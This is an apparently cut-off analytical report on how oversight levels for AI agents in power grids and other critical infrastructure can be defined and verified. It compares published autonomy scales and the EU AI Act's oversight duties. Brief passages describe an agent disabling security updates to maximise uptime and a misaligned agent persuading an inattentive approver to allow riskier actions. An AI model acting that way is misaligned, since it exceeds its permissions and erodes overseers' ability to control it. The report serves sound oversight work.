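# Measurable oversight levels for AI agents in critical infrastructure

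## AI agents in infrastructure and what an oversight level means

Companies that run power grids, waterworks, railways, telephone networks and payment systems are starting to let AI agents propose and carry out some work. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human intervention. An oversight level defines how decision rights are divided between the agent and its overseer, the person the company assigns to approve, watch or stop it. Each level applies to one kind of action under stated conditions. For example, a company might let an agent reorder a repair schedule on its own but require an engineer's approval before the agent opens a circuit breaker.

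Companies more often make the simpler promise that a human stays in the loop. An inspector can do little with that promise, and explaining why requires some definitions.

### What makes software an agent

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies in four other countries, describes an agent as a language model combined with external tools, data sources, memory and a planning workflow. The model reads the situation, picks a step, calls a tool (to query a database, send an email or send a command to another program, for example), reads the result and picks the next step. The company gives the agent a goal and some permissions but does not have to specify the steps.

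Infrastructure has run on automation for decades. A conventional controller follows rules that an engineer wrote and can inspect, but an AI agent can reach its goal in a way that nobody specified. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they force reboots.

People in the energy business use the word "agent" loosely. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten* ("from assistant to autonomous agent"), an article from a German specialist publisher, contrasts two official usages. The German Energy Agency uses the word for software components that exchange information and cooperate under fixed rules. The Federal Office for Information Security uses it for software based on a language model that can act without a person confirming each step. The article advises judging a system by its access rights rather than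 its label, and in particular by whether it only reads data or also writes it. An agent that only reads data can still mislead the people who rely on it, but they have to make any change to the grid themselves.

### Critical infrastructure and operational technology

Critical infrastructure means the systems that deliver services a society cannot do without for long. Legal definitions differ between countries but are usually based on the consequences of failure. US law, for instance, covers systems and assets whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety.

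Much of this infrastructure depends on operational technology (OT), which the US standards institute NIST defines as programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. A bad command to a dam gate or a water-treatment pump can injure people before anyone sees it, whereas a bad entry in an office accounts database costs money and someone corrects it. OT also has strict timing requirements, and much of the equipment is old and lacks standard data formats.

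Engineers commonly describe how the two relate with the Purdue model, which arranges a company's devices and networks in layers, from the physical process up to the business offices. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with eight other agencies in December 2025, gives examples of AI use in each layer.

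| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1, local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance load |
| 2, local supervision | Control systems and operating screens for one process or line | Models that warn staff of early equipment faults |
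| 3, site-wide supervision | Databases of past measurements, systems that coordinate a site | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to control-room staff |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Office IT | AI agents and language models for business workflows, joint analysis of OT and IT data |

Predictive machine learning typically runs at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data that the company has exported from the OT network. The agencies also offer voluntary advice that companies should almost certainly not use language models to make safety decisions in OT, and should limit AI's active control of OT where no human is in the loop.

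The layers are useful for a first classification, but they do not determine how much harm an agent can do. For example, maintenance tickets are queued in office IT. If an agent keeps moving the ticket for a corroded switch to the bottom of the queue, the switch will eventually fail, even though the agent never touched the OT network.

### What agents demonstrably do today

ASD’s ACSC opens its guidance by stating that agentic systems increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, but it gives no example or count with that statement. The public record is more limited than the statement suggests, and the cases below all come from electricity, so they provide little information about railways, telecoms or payments.

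The clearest deployment is at Duke Energy, a large US utility. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* describes agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that carry out parts of interconnection studies, the analyses a utility makes before it connects a new power plant or large customer. The agents prepare data and launch runs of conventional simulation software, while engineers direct the studies and make the final decisions. The article has a Duke managing director on record about the engineers' use of the agents. The reported cut in data preparation from about two weeks to hours is AWS's claim about its own product, and should count for less until someone else measures it.

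Two German cases are pilots. At a distribution company that Haufe does not name, software reads planning documents such as scanned site plans, requests missing documents without being prompted and copies details into the planning data. Staff check the results. A fixed workflow still determines what happens after each document, so the model does not yet choose its own next step. The second case is an agent for grid control rooms from the Fraunhofer research institute IOSB-AST. Unlike the planning software, which writes data, this agent has read-only access in its pilots. It calls hard-coded analysis tools, and Haufe concludes that it is still in effect an assistant, whatever its name.

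Other announcements concern future tools. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) covers the US energy department's Genesis Mission, which funds AI tools to manage grid operations and support control-room staff in real time. The funding shows what the department hopes for, but it isn't evidence that any control room uses such a tool.

None of the agents in these cases sends commands to OT. Agents elsewhere may do so, but regulators themselves do not know. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their AI use twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days, by mid-November (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). The order covers gas and water as well as electricity (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026). Connecticut's attorney general,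 William Tong, has said that utilities there use AI but that the extent is not public. His petition to the state's utility regulator asks for details of each AI system, including the level of human oversight (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). To answer such a question, companies need terms that describe levels of oversight.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop, in command

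The usual terms for oversight levels are spatial metaphors, and people use them inconsistently. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces them with a causal test, which amounts to checking what happens if the person does nothing.

A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. A mandatory sign-off counts, no matter how routine it has become.

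A human is on the loop if the process produces its output by default but the human can prevent, change or override it. For example, an engineer is on the loop if the agent acts after two minutes unless she objects, and in the loop if the agent must wait for her approval. The two rules may look almost alike on a screen, but if the engineer has left the room, only the first lets the agent change the grid.

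Baum and Laux also distinguish three kinds of on-the-loop oversight by timing. A person may watch the system live and intervene immediately, or review logs each day or week, which can only change what the system does in future. In the third kind, which they call anticipatory, a person sets boundaries beforehand and revises them based on experience.

"Out of the loop" usually means that nobody can affect an individual action while it is under way. This overlaps with the anticipatory case, since many engineers would call an agent that acts alone within preset bounds "out of the loop", while Baum and Laux would still place the person who sets the bounds "on the loop". Human-factors researchers instead use "out of the loop" for someone who is nominally watching but has lost track of what the system is doing.

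The term "in command" comes from European policy writing and refers to authority over the whole deployment, which covers whether to use the agent, which tasks to give it, and when to withdraw it. An operations director can be in command without seeing any of the agent's individual actions.

### Oversight, control and autonomy

Oversight roughly means watching, reviewing and answering for what a system does, while control means being able to change what happens. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish the two by timing and function. They define control as operational work before or during deployment that aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs damage or creates incentives to improve. They accept that some oversight is preventive, such as an alarm that alerts a person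 to an anomaly, but the alarm can prevent a failure only if the person has a control to use.

Oversight and control can exist separately. An engineer who can see an agent misbehave but has no working stop command has only oversight. A hard limit in a controller can still constrain an agent when nobody has reviewed it for five years, but this is control with no oversight.

Autonomy is how much the agent does without asking, and it varies separately from both. Manheim and Homewood mention automated fuel-injector pumps, which run far too fast for any person to supervise but stay under control because engineers defined the relevant limits and scenarios in advance. That works for a narrow device in a known environment. It gets much harder when the context shifts or when nobody has bounded the scope of action, as with a language-model agent that has many tools. An agent that asks permission for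 everything has very little autonomy, but if its overseer cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one, making it ask gives the company little control.

Writers disagree about what the word "oversight" should cover. Baum and Laux hold that human oversight in the statutory sense requires real preparedness and capacity to intervene, which includes much of what Manheim and Homewood call control. An oversight level has to specify both who reviews the agent and who can stop it, because knowing the first is of limited use without knowing the second.

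### A fictional distributor

A running example helps from here on. Imagine a regional electricity distributor with about 400,000 customers and one control room, which two engineers staff at night. The company has given an AI agent four jobs:

- It drafts outage notices to customers.
- It reorders maintenance tickets, which determines what the repair crews look at first.
- It adjusts voltage set points, the target voltages that automatic equipment at the substations then holds. A target that is too high can damage customers' appliances, and one that is too low makes motors overheat.
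- It proposes switching sequences after faults: ordered lists of switches to open and close, so as to isolate the damaged section and restore supply around it. A wrong step can put voltage on a line where a crew is working.

The first two jobs are office IT work, while the last two extend into OT, beyond where CISA and its partners typically find language models and beyond anything in the Duke or German cases. The example includes them because the difficult questions about oversight arise there.

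### Why "a human is in the loop" is not yet a checkable statement

Suppose the distributor assures its regulator that a human is in the loop for switching. To verify this, an inspector must first ask who the human is. It could be a control engineer with switching authorisation or a shift manager without it.

The assurance also depends on which action it covers. The engineer might confirm each switch operation, or confirm a sequence of twelve with one click. Baum and Laux illustrate this with a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency before any driver could react. The driver has a different role in each case, so no single phrase describes the car. Manheim and Homewood find a similar freedom in how managers draw the boundaries of a system. Managers can document the same production line, with a quality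 inspector at the end, as an automated line under outside oversight or as one system with a human in the loop.

The information the engineer sees matters as much. If she sees only the agent's summary of the fault, her approval is hardly an independent check, because she is relying on the agent's account of the facts to judge its proposal. She could check the proposal independently if she had the network diagram and the raw fault readings.

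The time available for each proposal also matters. During a storm, the agent may produce thirty proposals in an hour. One engineer handling them all has an average of two minutes for each, and less if they also have to answer phone calls.

Finally, the operator needs the power to refuse. Even with a reject button, she may lack that power if she has no other practical way to restore supply, or if her manager wants an explanation for every rejection. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which people are present only to meet a formal requirement, and the design does not enable or respect their judgement.

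Even if the distributor had the worst answer to every one of these questions, its assurance would still be true, because the sequence does wait for a click. Real statements have the same gaps. Duke's managing director told T&D World that its engineers "make all final engineering decisions". Nothing suggests otherwise, but the statement leaves open whether anyone checks the agents' data before the simulation runs on it. Engineers who once spent two weeks assembling that data by hand presumably noticed some errors as they worked.

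### Four working levels

This section uses four names for the distributor's rules: advice, approval, supervision and limits. These are working labels that no regulator or standards body has issued. Published scales grade a variety of things. The labels are names instead of numbers partly to avoid confusion with the Purdue levels. The table applies all four to one job, changing a voltage set point.

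| Level | How the set point changes | If the overseer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The agent recommends a value and the engineer enters it herself | Nothing changes |
| Approval | The agent prepares the command and sends it after the engineer agrees | Nothing changes |
| Supervision | The agent sends the command while the engineer watches and can stop it | The change goes ahead |
| Limits | The agent changes the value alone, inside a band that engineers set beforehand | The change goes ahead if it is inside the band |

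Advice and approval both require the engineer's agreement before a change takes effect, but they give the agent different access rights. Under advice the agent cannot write to the control system, so even a compromised or confused agent cannot change a value unless a person types it in. Under approval the agent can write to it, and the company relies on software to hold each command until the engineer agrees. Supervision has a narrower meaning here than in Manheim and Homewood, who use the word for oversight and control together. It makes sense only where the engineer can notice a bad change and stop it before it does harm. Under limits, people use their judgement to set the band, and something outside the agent has to enforce it.

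The four levels run from least to most freedom for the agent, but a level that gives the agent more freedom is not always more dangerous. A narrow voltage band that the substation equipment enforces may well protect customers better than a tired engineer who approves two hundred changes in a shift.

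## The scales proposed so far and what each one grades

Engineers have published scales for dividing work between people and machines since the 1970s, and the recent scales for AI agents draw heavily on them. Nearly all range from a person doing the task to a machine doing it, but some grade what the machine does, others grade the role left to a person, and one also includes how much harm an error could cause. Two infrastructure companies that both report "level 3" can therefore have very different arrangements.

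### The original ten levels

Most of these scales descend from one that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Its ten levels describe how a person and a computer share a single decision. In the version usually quoted, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, then narrows them down, then suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first and the person learns less and less about it, until at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

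The step from level 5 to level 6 is the same one that Baum and Laux use to separate in-the-loop from on-the-loop oversight.

This ladder covers the decision but not much of what leads up to it. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed grading four kinds of function separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, bases its own levels on their paper. The fictional distributor's agent might collect and interpret every fault reading, then leave the switching decision to the engineer. That looks like low automation on a single ladder, because the engineer decides. Grading the four functions separately shows high automation for acquisition and analysis, so an inspector can see that the engineer depends on the agent for her facts.

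### Four modes for infrastructure

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes the scale that deals most directly with critical infrastructure. It defines four modes of oversight and matches each to certain kinds of work.

| Mode | Person's role | Where they would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | None in routine operation; the system runs within preset safety constraints | Balancing load within milliseconds, stopping an electrical failure from cascading |
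| Human on the loop | Monitors the system and can interrupt, override or take back control | Predictive maintenance, steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Must approve before the system proceeds | Restoring or reconfiguring a service, where errors could cause major harm |
| Human in command | Sets goals, safety limits and the thresholds for escalation | Large-scale failures, cyber-warfare, disaster recovery |

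Their criteria for choosing a mode are task complexity, risk, the consequences of error, legal and ethical requirements, response time, cognitive load, and the respective strengths of people and AI. The criteria are sensible but have no thresholds or order of priority, and they often conflict. When supply is being restored after a storm, the serious consequences of error favor approval by a person, but the need to make many decisions quickly favors letting the agent act without it. Two competent engineers could therefore choose different modes for the distributor's switching job.

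The "human in command" mode also overlaps with the others. A system that runs unattended within constraints that managers set beforehand is out of the loop in one row of the table and under command in another. Sharma and Pursiainen partly anticipate this, since they describe the modes as ideal types that a company may switch between or run side by side for different functions. But the overlap matters in a crisis, where they recommend command. If the operations director has set the goals and limits for the night, somebody still has to decide whether the agent's next switching step needs approval. The command mode doesn't settle that, so the company also needs one of the other three.

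Their paper argues from the literature on crises and safety, without testing its proposal in a trial. The sector examples mostly concern robots. For energy, the examples are drones and vehicles that inspect pylons, pipelines and wind farms. They recommend on-the-loop or in-the-loop oversight for these, with command reserved for large outages. The banking and finance examples are physical security and surveillance, so they offer little guidance to a payment company with a software agent.

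### Five roles for the person who uses an agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, grades an agent by the role left to its user:

- **Operator (level 1).** The user plans the work and makes the decisions. The agent helps on request and may suggest actions, but it waits for approval before it carries them out.
- **Collaborator (level 2).** User and agent both plan and work, often in parallel. The user can edit what the agent produces and take over at any time.
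- **Consultant (level 3).** The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
- **Approver (level 4).** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or similar, or reaches an action that requires sign-off.
- **Observer (level 5).** The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other influence.

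The essay's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can build an agent to work at any of the five levels without changing its model or tools. The essay also separates autonomy from what it calls agency, the capacity to act, which depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. This distinction is useful for infrastructure, where a level 5 agent with read-only access may be much less dangerous than a level 2 agent that can open breakers.

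Two of the essay's terms could mislead infrastructure companies, however. A "user" can be another AI agent, so a level 3 label doesn't mean that the agent consults a human. And "approver" sits near the top of the scale because the agent seeks approval only for some actions. Under the approval level in the distributor example, every action in the class waits for the engineer, and a manager who reads "the user is an approver" might well assume this stricter arrangement.

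The essay leaves open how a level 4 agent would reliably recognise which actions are consequential enough to need sign-off. It also raises the possibility that a misaligned agent, one whose objectives conflict with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive approver to allow riskier actions. Both problems are easier to manage if the company sets the list of actions that need sign-off and enforces it outside the agent.

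#### Autonomy certificates

The essay proposes that third parties issue autonomy certificates, which would state the maximum level at which an agent can operate given its model, prompts, tools and operating environment. The issuer could be a government body, a nonprofit or a company. The essay gives the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group METR as examples.

To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", modelled on the safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a given setting. In the autonomy case, the developer would make the narrower claim that the agent operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests to check this claim. If the developer later added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, the certificate would lapse until the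 issuer had reviewed the change, though the review could be faster for a minor update.

This would appeal to a regulator because it ties the level to a specific configuration and requires someone other than the developer to check it. It depends on a good test of autonomy, and the essay's test has a weakness.

In the proposed test, an "assisted evaluation", the tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent passes, it counts as level 5. If it fails, the tester repeats the tasks while giving approvals and rejections, as a level 4 user would, and then gets more involved in each round until the agent passes. The kind of help it needed determines its level. Reaching level 1 takes five rounds, so the essay suggests starting from the level the tester expects.

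This gives a sensible answer for an agent that waits for permission, because the agent stalls when nobody is there and so fails the unaided round. But an agent that acts freely and makes bad decisions also fails that round. If the distributor's agent could operate switches without asking but got a third of its sequences wrong, it would need human help to reach the pass mark and would be graded below level 5, although nothing prevents it from acting alone. The test measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, but the overseer needs to know what it can do without her. An issuer could fix this by adding trials in which the agent can act without permission, which the essay's private tests would allow.

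### Approving a plan instead of an action

In January 2026 the chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, proposed six levels for AI agents in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) and invited comments on whether they were worth developing. The levels follow the format of the car industry's J3016 standard, which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation).

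At Reavis's level 0 the AI can only inform people. At level 1 it acts, but a person approves every action. At level 2 a person approves a whole plan or batch, and the agent carries out the steps without asking again. At level 3 the agent makes its own decisions within defined limits, such as expenses up to $1,000, and must escalate anything beyond them. At level 4 people only watch for anomalies and intervene. Level 5 agents could set their own goals, and Reavis thinks no enterprise should deploy one today.

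The distinction between levels 1 and 2 is the most useful part for the distributor. An engineer who confirms twelve switch operations one by one can stop after the fourth if a reading looks odd. If she confirms the sequence as a whole, she has to foresee the problem or catch it while the agent is working. Most of the other scales would put both arrangements under "human approval".

Reavis also insists that software must enforce the boundaries. In his view, a policy that restricts an agent to test systems is meaningless if the agent's credentials also work on live ones. His open questions include what an audit of a claimed level would look like and what evidence would demonstrate compliance.

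### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 lists "notional" levels of AI and autonomy. At level 0 a plant uses no AI. Level 1, "insight", covers optimisation, operational guidance and automated business processes that would not affect plant safety, security or control. From level 2 upwards the AI could affect them. At level 2 a person vets the AI's recommendations and carries them out. At level 3 the AI decides and acts with human oversight, and at level 4 it decides and acts without relying on people. The NRC expects that higher levels may need more regulatory scrutiny.

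The NRC scale is the only one here that builds consequence into the definition of a level, which produces odd results at the bottom. The NRC describes level 1 as human decision-making with a machine's assistance, but a business process that runs with no human decisions also fits there if it can't affect the plant. If the distributor used this scale, automatic outage notices would probably be level 1. Automatically reordering maintenance tickets looks equally clerical and also involves no human decisions, but it belongs at level 3 or 4 if a postponed repair counts as an effect on safety. An inspector therefore has to determine the consequences before assigning a level, and the table gives no method for doing so.

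The NRC also distinguishes autonomy from conventional automation, such as a reactor protection system that shuts the plant down when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. Conventional automation can therefore run entirely unattended and still fall outside the AI levels.

The NRC published a newer AI strategic plan on 29 September 2025. In it, the NRC's chief AI officer writes about making the agency's own processes more efficient, rather than about what a plant may hand over to a machine.

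### Aviation

EASA defines its levels more carefully than any other regulator discussed here, in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). In this scheme, authority means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

| Level | What the AI system does | End user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
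| 1B, assistance | Helps the user decide, for instance by presenting options | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts under the user's direction; the user can check every decision and intervene in every action | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions relatively independently; the user can intervene in every action | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; the user can override selected decisions after an alert | Limited |
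| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | None |

To classify a system, the applicant has to look at the high-level task that the user and the system perform together, such as descending the aircraft, and should avoid splitting it into small functions. According to EASA, splitting the task may push the level too high, because some low-level functions run without anyone being expected to oversee them. If several levels apply, the whole system takes the highest. The classification is static, so it doesn't change during a flight even if the pilot takes back some tasks. If in doubt, the applicant should assume the higher level.

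The tie-break rule is needed because EASA's descriptions of levels 1 and 2A overlap. EASA writes in one passage that at level 1 the user implements all actions, and in another that a level 1 system may implement some automatically. Its description of level 2A also includes systems that carry out a decision the user has already made, such as configuring an aircraft for landing. The distributor's approval level, where the agent sends a command after the engineer agrees, fits that description. A determined applicant could argue for 1B, but the tie-break rule puts it at 2A.

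Because the highest level applies to the whole system, the distributor's agent would get one classification for all four jobs. If it changed voltage set points within a band on its own, that job would determine the level, which would also apply to drafting notices. This is reasonable for EASA's purpose, because the AI level helps determine how much evidence an applicant must supply before approval, and that evidence should cover everything the system can do. But the level poorly describes what a person in a control room is supposed to be doing at a given moment.

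EASA treats the severity of failure as a separate dimension. For now, it will not accept machine-learning components at the most critical assurance levels, whatever role the human has.

In June, EASA (2026) opened a consultation on Proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. For a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also listed a level 0 for systems that process information automatically, with no direct user interaction and no link to a decision.

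### Railways and telephone networks

Urban railways have used grades of automation for decades, and the international standard IEC 62290 defines them. At grade 0 a driver runs the train on sight. At grade 1 the driver still drives, but equipment enforces signals or speed limits. At grade 2 the train drives itself between stations while a driver in the cab watches the track and can take over. At grade 3 there is no driver, but an attendant stays on board. At grade 4 the train needs no staff on board.

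An inspector can determine most of this by riding the train and reading the operating rules. Driving a train on a closed track involves a short, stable list of functions, so the standard can assign each one to staff or equipment. An AI agent with many tools has no such list until somebody writes one. Even a grade 4 line still has people in a control centre, but the grade doesn't specify how many trains each of them watches, which is an important omission.

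TM Forum, an association of telecoms companies and their suppliers, has six levels for autonomous networks, from manual operation at level 0 to full autonomy at level 5. The assessor divides network operation into tasks and records whether people, the system or both handle each stage of a task. The stages are execution, monitoring, analysis, decisions, and translating business goals into instructions for the network. At low levels the system handles only execution, and it takes over translating goals last. The assessor then combines the task scores, typically as a weighted average, into a level for an area of operations or the whole network.

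The telecoms company usually scores itself, sometimes with help from a supplier or an outside assessor. It has an incentive to score high because the industry treats a higher level as progress and companies advertise it. The NRC's levels create the opposite incentive, because a higher level may bring more scrutiny. A regulator using the telecoms method would want the individual task scores, because the average can look moderate even when the system performs a dangerous task almost alone, if people do nearly all the work in ten harmless ones.

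### The scales compared

The last column of this table is a judgement from the published definitions and not the result of a trial.

| Scale | What it grades | Unit | Could an inspector settle the level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | How a person and a computer share a decision | Single decision | Mostly, by checking whether the computer waits and what it reports |
| Sharma and Pursiainen | Human role; consequence is one criterion for choosing it | Function | The mode in use, yes; whether it is the right mode, no |
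| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | User's role, as a design choice | Whole agent in a stated environment | Partly; the proposed test can mistake poor performance for restraint |
| Reavis | What a person authorises: an action, a plan or a boundary | Whole system, possibly varying by action | Up to level 3, from the approval gates and enforced limits |
| NRC | Human role and consequence for the plant | One use of AI | Only after a separate finding on consequences |
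| EASA | Machine functions and the user's authority | Whole system, at its highest capability | Largely, from design documents and a tie-break rule |
| Rail grades | Which functions staff perform | Train operation on a line | Yes |
| TM Forum | Machine capability, as the share of each task the system performs | Task, combined into a network score | Task by task, with access to records; the total depends on the weights |

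Inspectors can most easily verify levels that depend on something they can observe, such as whether a command waits for approval or whether anyone is on the train. They have the most trouble with levels that depend on a state of mind, such as EASA's level 2B, which requires the user and the system to share an awareness of the situation. Inspectors cannot confirm from design documents that the pilot has this awareness.

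### The case against levels

Some researchers think levels are the wrong tool altogether. Their criticisms concern changes in context, trust, and people's loss of situational awareness (an accurate picture of what the system and its surroundings are doing). Manheim and Homewood report that Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo reviewed these criticisms in 2024 and agreed with them.

For example, an engineer at the distributor who approves switching sequences on a quiet day has the network diagram open and time to read it. During a storm, she has far less time for each proposal, and several sensors may have failed. The level is "approval" on both days, but her approval is a serious check only on the quiet day.

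The engineer's awareness can also fade while the oversight level stays the same. If the agent has adjusted voltages well for six months, she has had little reason to follow how the network responds, so she is less able to recognise a bad set point than she was on the first day.

A single task can also mix several modes. After a fault, the agent might collect readings with nobody watching, wait for approval of its plan, and then carry out the steps while the engineer stands ready to stop it. A single level for "fault restoration" would describe only one of these three arrangements.

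Manheim and Homewood argue that most levels assume a single loop, in which someone observes, orients, decides and acts, and place the human inside or outside it. The loop comes from the military strategist John Boyd, and in his version nearly all the complexity lies in orienting, which means making sense of what one has observed. Levels of autonomy describe who decides and who acts, but most of the failures that critics list occur in orienting. A scale can therefore describe decision rights accurately and still miss those failures.

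### Attaching levels to actions and conditions

The usual reply is to keep levels but apply each one to a kind of action under stated conditions, rather than to the whole system, and to allow it to change. Sharma and Pursiainen move in this direction by letting modes differ by function. Reavis suggests that an agent which normally works within boundaries could go back to needing approval for each action when monitoring detects an anomaly or during a security incident. Methnani and colleagues proposed a similar idea, variable autonomy, in 2021. Manheim and Homewood consider it potentially useful, at least where the person can understand the situation and exercise judgement quickly enough.

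This handles mixed modes well because the distributor can assign separate levels to data collection, plan approval and execution, and an inspector can check each one. It also handles changes in context, as long as somebody has identified the relevant conditions beforehand. A rule for storms, for example, won't help when a cyberattack corrupts the sensor readings in calm weather.

EASA's static classification is compatible with this approach. EASA distinguishes the full set of tasks a system could ever receive, which the static level describes, from the tasks it has at a given moment. A system that manages altitude might control only speed during cruise, but also flaps and thrust during the climb.

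An infrastructure company needs to record both the current level and the highest level. If the distributor recorded only the current level, it could collect evidence for approval and then switch to supervision during the first big storm, with no evidence that supervision works. The engineer on the night shift needs the current level to know whether the next command requires her approval.

Reavis acknowledges that finer levels can make the framework unwieldy, and asks how to vary the levels without causing this. With four jobs and separate rules for normal and storm operation, the distributor already has eight settings. Each further condition adds more, and an engineer who misremembers a setting may expect the agent to wait when it is about to act. A short list of conditions and a screen that always displays the current level would help.

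The reply is weakest on situational awareness. When a storm moves voltage control from "limits" back to "approval", the engineer regains her authority at once. But the agent has been setting the voltages for months, so her understanding of the network returns more slowly, and the agent's first proposals will arrive before she has regained it.

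## What laws and official guidance require

None of the laws and guidance documents below requires an infrastructure company to use a particular scale of oversight levels. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding rule, since it requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But it probably covers fewer control-room agents than its wording on critical infrastructure suggests, and the relevant duties apply only from December 2027. Most of the other documents are voluntary, and a Californian bill that would have required human approval did not become law.

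### When infrastructure AI is high-risk under the AI Act

Most of the Act's duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that qualify, and its entry on critical infrastructure covers AI "safety components" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Telephone networks come under digital infrastructure, but the entry does not include railways or payment systems.

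Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes a safety component as a system that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but that the infrastructure can function without. One of its examples is a system that monitors water pressure. The European Commission's help site for the Act also lists a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

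The Commission has also drafted guidelines on the test. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing from the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft excludes systems that perform no direct protective function and systems that companies use solely for cybersecurity.

On that reading, most of what the fictional distributor's agent does falls outside the high-risk class. Drafting outage notices and reordering maintenance tickets protect nobody directly, although a badly ordered queue can lead to a failure. Voltage control is harder to classify, because it prevents damage to appliances but is also needed to run the network. Switching sequences mainly restore supply, since conventional relays have already cut off the faulty line by the time the agent proposes one. The high-risk rules might therefore not cover an agent that could put voltage on a line where a crew is working,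 even though they would cover a fire-alarm controller.

A regulator could argue for a wider reading. The Act's general definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers health, safety or property, and a wrong switching step clearly does that. A recital can help interpret an article but can't override it. Until the Commission finalizes its guidelines or a court rules, a company with a switching agent would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading.

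The classification also depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) states in its instructions and sales material. A provider might describe an agent as an optimisation tool to keep it out of the high-risk class. If the distributor then used the agent for a protective task, the distributor could legally become the provider, with the provider's duties. The same applies to a distributor that builds its own agent on a purchased language model.

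Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems, such as those that only do preparatory work. McCann FitzGerald thinks this exemption has limited relevance to infrastructure. As the Commission's fire-alarm example suggests, a system with a direct role in preventing physical damage is unlikely to count as merely preparatory.

A second route, Article 6(1), covers AI in products that EU law already regulates. According to the European Commission, the AI must be a safety component of such a product, or the product itself, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment. Rail systems can qualify this way. But for rail, the Act mostly leaves the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account in future rail legislation, so a railway cannot assume that the oversight article applies to it directly.

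### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Paragraph 4 lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. For the distributor, this would mean telling the engineer which kinds of fault the agent handles badly and showing her enough of the network to notice when the agent goes wrong. The Act sets no threshold for proper understanding, and even the provider may not have a complete list of limitations for an agent built on a language model.

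The engineer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This requirement is weak because an engineer who can explain automation bias may still approve a faulty sequence on a night shift, and the Act sets no minimum for how often she must catch errors.

The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. If the agent labels a line "isolated", the engineer needs to know whether it has confirmed that from switch positions or inferred it from a drop in current. An assessor could test this by asking engineers to interpret outputs with known meanings, but would have to choose the pass mark.

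The overseer must be able to decide not to use the system "in any particular situation", and to disregard, override or reverse its output. This is demanding for the distributor because it applies even during a storm, when working without the agent would take three times as many staff. Reversal also has physical limits, because the engineer can reopen a switch that the agent closed wrongly but cannot undo a resulting injury.

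Finally, the human overseer must be able to intervene, or to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. A stop command sent after step seven of a twelve-step switching sequence could leave a hospital on its backup generator, and it may not recall commands the agent has already sent to the substations. To test the stop function, an inspector needs the company to specify in advance which state it considers safe at each stage.

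Nothing in the list requires approval before each action. In suitable conditions, any of the four working levels could satisfy Article 14, including the limits level, under which the agent acts alone inside a preset band. The Act requires a second person to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems.

### Logging and the deployer's duties

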